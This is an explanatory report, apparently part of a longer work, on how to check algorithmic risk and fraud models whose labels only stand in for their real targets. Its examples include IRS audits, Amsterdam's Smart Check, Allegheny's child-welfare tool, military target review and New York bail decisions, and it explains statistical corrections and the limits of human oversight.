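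The operational audits could not explain this gap, because they have selective labels. The labels can also be wrong, because the IRS conducts 94% of its EITC audits by post and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer in time. An unanswered letter can therefore be recorded as an error, as it could in HMRC's Child Benefit checks.

The research audits avoid the selection problem and record every type of error on a return. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing EITC returns. A simulated model that targeted the largest overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, but one that targeted the most underreported tax of any kind selected them at a lower rate.

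Two invented claimants show how the ranking can reverse:

| | Overclaimed credits | Other underreported tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plumber who hides most of his business income | $2,000 | $7,000 | $9,000 |
| An aunt who claims for a nephew who lived elsewhere | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the aunt first, while one that predicts all underreported tax ranks the plumber first. In the research audits, the EITC claimants who underreported the most tax often had business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, such as the rule that the child must live with the taxpayer for more than half the year.

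The IRS says publicly that its main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. One reason for this choice is that about 25% of EITC spending is estimated to be paid in error, and another is that audits by mail to check where a child lives are cheap. In the simulations, switching the target to total underreported tax while auditing the same number of EITC claimants detected more unpaid tax and reduced the share of audited taxpayers who were Black. It also made each audit more expensive, because examiners would have to check more business accounts.

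Whether overclaimed credits are the wrong label depends on the IRS's goal, just as the choice between cost and illness depended on the hospital's. If the goal is to recover unpaid tax, the label misses much of it. The label also doesn't explain the whole gap, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that features such as proxies for child custody are less informative for some groups. They could not test this on the real model in their published work, because the IRS keeps the model's details confidential to stop taxpayers gaming it.

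### Correcting many scores with a few verified cases

A random audit is expensive, and a model can score every case almost for free. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two to estimate a total or an average. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every case and take the average score.
2. Draw a random sample and establish the truth for each case in it.
3. Measure how far the scores were off in the sample, and shift the overall average by that amount.

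As a formula,

corrected estimate = average score for all cases + (true rate in the sample − average score in the sample)

Suppose a model predicts fraud in 8% of 10,000 cases on average. In a random sample of 500, it predicts 8.5%, but investigators find fraud in 5%. The corrected estimate is

8% + (5% − 8.5%) = 4.5%

or about 450 frauds instead of 800. The office could have ignored the model and used the 5% from its sample. But the sample happened to contain slightly riskier cases than the population, with an average score of 8.5% instead of 8%, and the formula adjusts for this.

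The gain in precision depends on the model. The 5% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the scores follow the truth closely, the margin on the corrected estimate might be about 1.3 points, but if they are mostly noise, the correction can make the estimate less precise than the sample alone.

The correction adjusts only the total. If an office stops 800 payments based on the scores, knowing that there are only about 450 frauds does not show which of those payments are fraudulent. The correction can also hide errors that differ between groups. To check a minority with only 50 people in the sample, the office would have to estimate their true rate from those 50, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

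The corrected estimate also depends on the verified labels. If the investigators in the example recorded overpayments instead of fraud, it would be an estimate of overpayments. Having two people label each case catches some mistakes, but Chew and colleagues point out that both can give the same wrong answer on a difficult case.

### Four checks before trusting the correction

The formula is valid only if the verified cases represent the population, but organisations often verify whatever cases they already have. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package that researchers at Meta built to check this and other assumptions before correcting anything. The package has four levels, shown here with the questions a benefit office would ask at each.

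| Level | Question for a benefit office |
|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the investigated claims resemble all claims? |
| Unit | Does the score match the truth for each claim? |
| Estimate | Do the scores give the right total? |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other towns and years? |

If the verified cases are unrepresentative, the package can give more weight to the types of case that are too rare among them. For cases with features x, the weight is

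w(x) = share of x in the population / share of x in the verified sample

Suppose a messaging service has 100,000 accounts, and users have reported 5,000 of them. Reviewers check 900 reported accounts and find 360 scams, then check 100 unreported accounts and find one. The raw rate is 361 in 1,000, or 36%. But reported accounts make up only 5% of the service, so the weighted rate is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%

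The weights remove the distortion but make the estimate sensitive to individual labels. Each unreported account in the sample stands for 950 accounts, and if reviewers had found two scams among the unreported accounts instead of one, the estimate would have been 3.9%. A standard measure of the lost precision is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 111, so the 1,000 labels give roughly as precise an estimate as 111 labels from a simple random sample.

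Meta had the same problem when it estimated how common scams were on a messaging platform. It had expert labels for about 42,000 accounts out of more than a million, mostly from a queue that over-represented flagged content. In that sample, 31.9% of accounts were scams, but weighting reduced the estimate to 3.0%. Prediction-powered inference without the weights reduced one proxy's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure. Darmon and colleagues altered their published numbers to protect confidentiality, but say the relative sizes are right. They also warn that 3.0% is only the best available estimate, because the weights were too uneven for the sample to support a firm one.

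The team tested three possible substitutes for expert review: a larger-scale human review and two classifiers based on language models. After weighting, the human review caught 17.3% of the scams and the classifiers caught 31.6% and 30.1%. Meta rejected all three. The human review had agreed closely with the experts on the original queue, so it would have passed a test on that queue alone.

An office that uses a language model to label its "verified" cases has the same problem. The labels may be cheap and consistent, but they are another proxy. People still need to verify a random sample of them, or the formula will adjust one model to match another.

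A proxy can also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Meta wanted to know early whether an experiment would affect customers' non-payment, which takes at least 60 days to appear. A model's predictions were too noisy to use for individual customers, but they got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons across 22 experiments. Meta now uses the predictions to decide whether to go ahead, and waits for the real outcome when the size of the effect matters. A fraud office that acts on individual claimants cannot use a proxy this way, because errors that cancel out in an average still affect particular people.

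Meta built the package and has run its main trials. Darmon and colleagues describe six uses there. Meta accepted a proxy in four of them, once after correction, and rejected every candidate in the other two. These cases show that the checks can change decisions, but they don't independently test whether those decisions were right.

### When nobody can observe the target

Random audits and verified samples work only if someone can establish the truth. Nobody can do this for "latent risk" in a family or for crimes that never reach the police. Guerdan and colleagues recommend several weaker checks for these situations.

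One test suggested for child-welfare models like Allegheny's is *outcome cross-validation*, in which developers check a model trained on one label against other labels. Good results count in the model's favour only if the labels have different faults. Suppose a child-protection agency watches 1,000 families closely and rarely sees another 1,000, and serious neglect occurs in 20% of each group. If substantiated reports and new reports each capture 80% of the neglect in the first group and 20% in the second, the two labels have the same fault.

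| Outcome | Closely watched families | Rarely seen families |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect (unobserved) | 20% | 20% |
| Substantiated report | 16% | 4% |
| New report | 16% | 4% |
| Hospital admission for a serious injury | 2% | 2% |

A model that detects only whether the agency watches a family would predict both kinds of report well without detecting neglect, and only a test against the hospital label would reveal this fault.

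*Sensitivity analysis* starts from the errors that a label might contain and works out how large they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose investigators confirm fraud in 40% of flagged cases in group A and 30% in group B, so the system appears less reliable for group B. If they detect 80% of the fraud in flagged cases from group A but only 60% in group B, the true rates are

40% / 0.8 = 50% and 30% / 0.6 = 50%

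and the difference disappears. The conclusion therefore holds only if investigators are more than three-quarters as good at detecting fraud in group B as in group A. Someone still has to judge whether a gap that large is plausible. Among the aggravated assaults in Fogliato's police data, the arrest rate for Black offenders was about 71% of the rate for White ones, so in some settings it is.

Researchers can also test a method on synthetic data, where they know the target because they invented it. Guerdan and colleagues warn that such tests depend on the assumed form of the errors, and that researchers often design the data to highlight the problem their method solves. A good result shows the method can work, but not that the errors in real records take the assumed form.

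The oracle test involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly, so it requires no data. For example, a model that perfectly predicted overclaimed credits for the IRS would still rank a plumber who hid $7,000 of tax below an aunt who wrongly claimed a credit for her nephew but hid no tax. The test can therefore reveal a mismatch between the label and the true target before anyone builds the model, when the label is easiest to change. It can't measure how often the mismatch matters, and it reveals only the problems that the people running it think of.

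### Coston's falsification test

It is also possible to test whether a model predicts something it should not. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of *discriminant validity*, the requirement that a measure does not capture a different concept. A tool for diagnosing depression, for example, should not turn out to be mainly a detector of chronic pain. The test works as follows:

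1. The analyst names one or more outcomes that the model may reasonably predict, and one that it should not, such as gender.
2. On part of the test data, the analyst converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, a step called *Platt scaling*.
3. On the rest, the analyst measures how wrong each probability was for each person and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
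4. The analyst shuffles the outcomes many times within each person, to see how often chance alone would rank the forbidden outcome as badly as the model did.
5. If chance would rarely do so, the result is "discriminant", which counts as a pass. Any other result is "indiscriminant", which Coston defines as inconclusive.

If there is only one permitted outcome, a paired comparison of the errors replaces the ranking.

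Coston tried the test on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, coded as White or non-White, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people.

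The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93% of the people in the data were White. Platt scaling is meant to put the outcomes on a common scale, but it does not make them equally hard to predict. After scaling, a score with no information about either outcome would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss, the usual measure of error for probabilities, would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would appear to predict race better.

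The AU-ROC is stronger evidence because the share of White applicants doesn't affect it. The model was meant to predict academic success, but it predicted race better, with an AU-ROC of 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam.

Coston also tested a version trained to hide race. It did not pass either, but this result is harder to interpret. That version's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the three permitted outcomes, so the large White majority may explain much of the failure. Without Platt scaling, both versions would have appeared to pass.

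The second trial used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was rearrest within two years. Coston tested whether the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted being under 25, and better than it predicted being Black. COMPAS failed both tests. The result for age was not close. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that applied because Coston was testing two hypotheses together. If Coston had tested only race, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

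Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence that the score predicts reoffending. Coston acknowledges that the test can show only whether the score predicts rearrest better than it predicts age or race, not whether rearrest is a good measure of reoffending. The data also leave out defendants the courts kept in jail, although courts use such scores to decide whom to release.

An inconclusive result does not show that a model is faulty, because sound models can get one too. The test is designed to pass a faulty model, one that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted ones, no more than 5% of the time, but it does not limit how often a sound model fails. Suppose an analyst tests 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones on small datasets. About 95 of the faulty models would get an inconclusive result, but 60 of the sound ones might too. Sound models would then account for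 60 of the 155 inconclusive results, or 39%.

Coston recommends collecting more test data first, then re-examining the label and the purpose of the model. Adjusting the model repeatedly until it passes would make the test worthless, because some version would eventually pass by chance.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Tests on old records also cannot show how a system will behave with new applicants. Amsterdam's city government tried to find out with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. The city gave *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and results from its use. *MIT Technology Review*'s account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

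Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to replace the caseworkers' first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

Amsterdam took more precautions than Rotterdam had. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and limited it to 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment and other impact assessments. The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped some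 features in response to its comments. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The training label was weaker than the safeguards around it. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted this judgement was subjective. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

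The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

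The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because the label was more common among non-Dutch applicants (the table's figures imply about 60%, compared with about 47% for Dutch applicants). Every measure except the first relies on the label being correct, so if past investigators had judged non-Dutch people more harshly, the table would understate how many of them the model wrongly flagged.

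Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers had a different bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

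The city then reweighted its training cases. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than under the old process. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

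The model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have fixed the excess flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, and some of the change may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

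The pilot's design made the cause harder to find. Because Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could not compare the model's decisions with theirs on the same applications. It could have randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, then investigated a random sample of the unflagged cases from each. Privacy law also prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

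Smart Check's failure is evidence against approving a model based on old data alone, because the model passed the city's chosen test after reweighting and then failed it in use. A single failed pilot is only weak evidence that no such model can be fair. The city stopped within months because it had decided in advance what to measure and had checked the results.

### When nobody learns the truth

Military targeting allows some of these tests. A command could check 200 random entries in its target database against recent satellite images, public maps and local websites. If 2% of sites change use each year and the entries are ten years old, this audit would find about 36 outdated entries. It could have detected the kind of error that led to the Minab strike.

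Membership in an armed group is much harder to establish, and a strike often destroys the evidence. People killed in the strike cannot be questioned, investigators may be unable to reach the site, and the attacker may record the target's status using the same intelligence that justified the attack. In such cases, there is no verified sample for prediction-powered inference. Testing a model on several labels helps little if they all come from the same phone surveillance, and a pilot study cannot show how many of the completed strikes were aimed at actual members of the group.

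Sensitivity analysis is still possible, but the range it gives may be too wide to use. Suppose a military strikes 100 people whom a system identified as fighters. Independent investigators establish the truth in 20 cases and find that 16 were fighters. If none of the other 80 were fighters, the system's precision was 16%, and if all of them were, it was 96%. The 80% found in the investigated cases would be a fair estimate only if those cases were selected at random, but investigators tend to hear about strikes that relatives or journalists have already questioned. If the military struck another 900 people, and investigators established the truth at the same rate and with the same results, the range would still be 16% to 96%.

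## Human judgement as a check and as an alternative

Organisations that cannot measure a system's errors often offer a different assurance: a person reviews every flag. The Israeli military has said this about its targets, Allegheny County about its hotline scores, and the engineer who built the VA contract tool about cancellations. The assurance depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer has information about the target that the system lacked.
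2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer is free to disagree with the system.
4. Somebody also looks for true targets that the system never flagged.

A weakness in one premise reduces the value of the others. In the benefit office with 1,000 claims, 70 of the 100 flags were wrong. Suppose a reviewer has useful information about half of those 70, has time to look at half of that half, and overrules the system in 80% of the cases where they find a mistake. They will clear

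70 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 14

people. Precision rises from 30% to 35%, even if the reviewer never clears a real fraud by mistake, and the 20 frauds that the system missed stay missed.

### The Allegheny scores that went wrong

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a technical fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how hotline workers in Allegheny County used the Family Screening Tool. From August 2016, the tool showed workers a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or more for any child, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

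The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had computed some scores from incomplete histories. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw. They excluded calls where the worker had no real choice, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. That left 11,802 calls.

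| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All calls displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly displayed as mandatory | 57% |

The workers took some account of the tool. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. But they were also good at recognising families whose scores were too low. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families in the first row of the table, compared with 15% of those in the second row.

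Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with about 45% of calls overall. Below the top range of scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

The workers could tell when the tool was wrong because they had information the faulty calculation lacked. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

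The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who relies only partly on the score and also reads the file will investigate more of the families with bad histories, even without spotting an error. This protects children, but the protection would disappear if workers stopped reading the files.

The study also defines error narrowly. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have computed, but even the correct score predicted foster care and new reports, not maltreatment. The workers therefore made up for a faulty calculation. The study's data cannot show whether they could also compensate for a badly chosen label, which is a harder question.

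### Twenty seconds per name

A reviewer needs time to examine a file. In Abraham's investigation of Lavender, one Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Common Dreams quotes the same officer, identified as B., as saying that he handled dozens of names a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said staff at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice.

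The Conversation quotes the military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts. The military's and officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did.

If the officers are right, the check could remove very few errors. Suppose 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, as the reported 10% error rate implies, and 90% of those were men. That share is plausible because the reported mistakes included police officers and men who had been given a militant's phone. Rejecting every woman would then remove 370 names and raise precision from 90% to 90.9%.

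Longer reviews would have required more staff. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At 30 minutes each, the same list would take about 165 people two weeks, which is a large team but a possible one for an army at war. RUSI suggests that the likely reasons for such hurried reviews are undue trust in the machine, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness.

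Civilian agencies face the same trade-off. HM Revenue & Customs postponed a useful payroll check for Child Benefit when it ran short of experienced staff. In September 2026, after the Minab strike, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of military decisions that use AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

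### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even reviewers with enough time may trust the machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. It leads to *commission errors*, in which people act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and *omission errors*, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence risked an omission error. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

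*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares what 41 policy documents require of reviewers with research on what people can do. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations can make oversight worse, because they may lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

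Green also argues that requiring human review does harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. This argument depends on his claim that review usually fails, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which laypeople made simulated decisions, and he acknowledges the Allegheny results as a contrary case. He thinks better design could help, for example by asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. His evidence justifies asking an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors, though it doesn't show that reviewers never do.

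A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how a reviewer can distrust a machine and still pass on its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran it in 2023:

1. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.
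2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" ones used both, and favoured men and Germans.
3. They recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned more if the applicant had performed well.

The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Professionals who decided without a model tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women.

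Yet nobody followed the advice closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A weak influence can still matter if it always pushes in the same direction. If a model prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers who would otherwise have chosen men and women equally often agree with it 55% of the time, they will hire 550 men and 450 women.

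*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment was a hard test for reviewers, though, because it gave them the same few facts about each applicant that the models had, whereas a recruiter who meets candidates has more information.

Automation bias is hard to detect outside an experiment. A reviewer who approves 95% of flags may be deferring to the machine, or the flags may be good. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is difficult to show that the machine has unduly influenced anyone when people disagree about the right outcome, as they often do about fairness in hiring. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. An office that knows the right answer in some cases could test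 its reviewers by adding those cases to their queue without telling them. If the reviewers approve 45 of 50 wrong flags, they are catching only one error in ten.

### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers may have formal authority to overrule a system and still have good reasons not to. Suppose a fraud reviewer expects a certain amount of blame, F, for approving an inquiry into an innocent claimant, and a different amount, M, for clearing someone who turns out to be a fraudster. If p is the chance that the flagged claimant committed fraud, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will approve the flag whenever

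p > F / (F + M)

If clearing a fraudster brings ten times as much blame as approving a wrong flag, the reviewer will approve any flag with more than a 9% chance of being right. In the benefit office, where the average chance is 30%, that could mean approving nearly every flag. Most of the wrong flags would still go through, even though the reviewer was behaving sensibly and had full information and plenty of time.

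Allegheny's workers seem to have been free to override recommendations, since they left about a third of the "mandatory" calls uninvestigated. The professionals in the European experiment described less freedom. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they saw their role as representing their employer, and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

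Green adds that human review can shift blame from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective could have done more checking, but did not make the decision to use a system with that error rate.

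### Targets that nobody flagged

Most reviewers see only the cases that a system has flagged. In the benefit office, perfect reviewers would clear all 70 innocent claimants and raise precision to 100%. The detection rate would remain at 60%, because reviewers would never see the other 20 frauds.

Allegheny is unusual because a worker handles every call, whatever its score. Workers chose to investigate around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, which is how they found many of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated. If the county had sent them only the high-scoring calls, they could not have corrected those errors. An office that screens thousands of records cannot read them all, but it can also review records that staff refer and audit others at random.

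### Judges and a model in New York

An organisation could let the model decide alone if reviewers add little, or go back to human judgement if the model is poor. The best-known comparison of the two is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to base each pretrial release decision only on whether the defendant would come back to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court appearances.

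Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, using the model's rankings to decide whom to jail could reduce missed appearances by about 25% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by about 42% without increasing missed appearances.

These comparisons face the problem of selective labels, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers' main solution relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less by chance. An example with invented numbers shows how it works:

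1. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them miss court.
2. A strict judge gets 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom 110 miss court.
3. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and has the model "jail" the 100 with the highest scores. The files show that 45 of those 100 missed court.
4. That leaves 800 released defendants and 90 missed appearances, so the model has done better than the strict judge with the same number in jail.

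Every outcome in this comparison is on record because the lenient judge released all the defendants. But the comparison can test only the model's choices of additional people to jail. The headline figures also depend on the model releasing people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files. If judges jailed people because of something in the courtroom that isn't in the files, those estimates are too optimistic. The gains remained when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were moderately riskier than released defendants with similar files.

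The study also considers whether the judges were pursuing other aims. It uses the term *omitted payoffs* for things that matter to the decision-maker but are absent from the label. A judge might release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing but would lose their job if jailed, or hold one who would certainly turn up but might hurt a former partner. Both decisions look like mistakes when they are scored on missed appearances.

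Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they had data for and found that the model's choices could reduce arrests for every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This rules out the simplest defence of the judges, that they were accepting more missed court appearances in exchange for less violence. The researchers could not check aims involving jobs, children or illness, which were not in the data.

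### Judges who override a recommendation

In most American courts that use a risk score, the judge can ignore it. Green cites studies from several jurisdictions where judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. A model's simulated gains may therefore shrink when people apply it. However, judges might have had good reasons for some of the extra detentions, so a higher jailing rate is not in itself evidence of error.

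Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether the judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations. They too dealt with missing outcomes by comparing judges who had received similar cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

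The researchers found suggestive evidence that the minority of judges who used their discretion well made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to dramatic recent events. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny, these judges seem to have met the first premise. A court that judged overrides only by their average quality would take discretion away from every judge, including this minority.

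### The label that scores the judges

Both bail studies compare people with a model by counting recorded misconduct, and the model has an advantage because its developers trained it to predict that outcome. Suppose a court must jail one of two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Would miss court | Would commit a violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 2 |
| Group B | 20 | 10 |

Suppose a court uses a model trained on court appearances to decide which defendants to jail, and those it releases miss 20 hearings and commit 10 violent offences. A judge worried about violence would jail a different group, and the defendants released would miss 40 hearings and commit two violent offences. The model's decisions lead to half as many missed hearings as the judge's but five times as many violent offences, so which decisions are better depends on the outcome used to compare them.

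New York suited the comparison because the law specified failure to appear as the target, and courts record who turns up. When the label is rearrest, even a judge who aims to predict reoffending can score badly. In the earlier example of Adam and Ben, Ben was likely to commit more offences, but police were likely to arrest Adam more often because he lived in a more heavily policed area. A judge who understood local policing would consider Ben the greater risk. A study that scored decisions by rearrest would count this as an error and might conclude that the judge should have followed the model.

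Guerdan and colleagues describe this as a general fault in research on people and algorithms, because people usually reason about the target while researchers score them against the label. The same fault can also make people look more accurate than they are. If caseworkers' past decisions are used as the label, as they were for Amsterdam's Smart Check, a caseworker who repeats old habits will appear accurate.

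The European hiring experiment largely avoided the problem because the researchers had measured every applicant's performance, including that of applicants nobody chose. Most professionals would have earned more by always following either type of model than they earned by making their own choices. The researchers had fitted the models to the same 528 applicants, which probably exaggerated the models' advantage. Employers rarely get even this much evidence, since they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job.

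## Who must show that a proxy is good enough

When neither an audit nor a human reviewer can establish how well a proxy tracks its target, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Robodebt, the Australian government asserted debts and left recipients to disprove them. The opposite rule would require the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system, to show that its proxy is good enough before acting on anyone.

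### The argument of "Against Predictive Optimization"

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a detailed case for the second rule. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals, and then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers promise that these systems will be accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
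2. A system that exercises power over people must at least keep those promises to be legitimate.
3. Seven flaws undermine the promises. They come from the way developers build such models, so they will recur in new applications.
4. Technical fixes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive.
5. A new application should therefore count as illegitimate until its deployer has answered each objection.

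The seven flaws are:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because they are moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- The label differs from the target, as when arrest stands for offending.
- The people a model scores differ from those it learned from. In some places that use one American pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detain too many people.
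- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple model with two features performed about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Error rates differ between groups, and no model can equalise every measure of fairness when the groups' base rates differ.
- People need a way to contest decisions, but explaining a complex model and hearing appeals uses up the savings that developers promise.
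- People adapt to the score. Officials rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained, partly because patients might have had less reason to look after their own kidneys.

To test the third step, Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and selected eight widely used systems with serious consequences. These included COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the algorithm in the hospital study. They found some evidence for every flaw in every system, but they class it as concrete in only 22 of the 56 combinations, and 12 of those 22 concern COMPAS and Allegheny. For the other 34, they rely on studies of related systems or on their own analysis. They reasonably blame many of these gaps on companies' secrecy, but secrecy is not evidence that a flaw exists.

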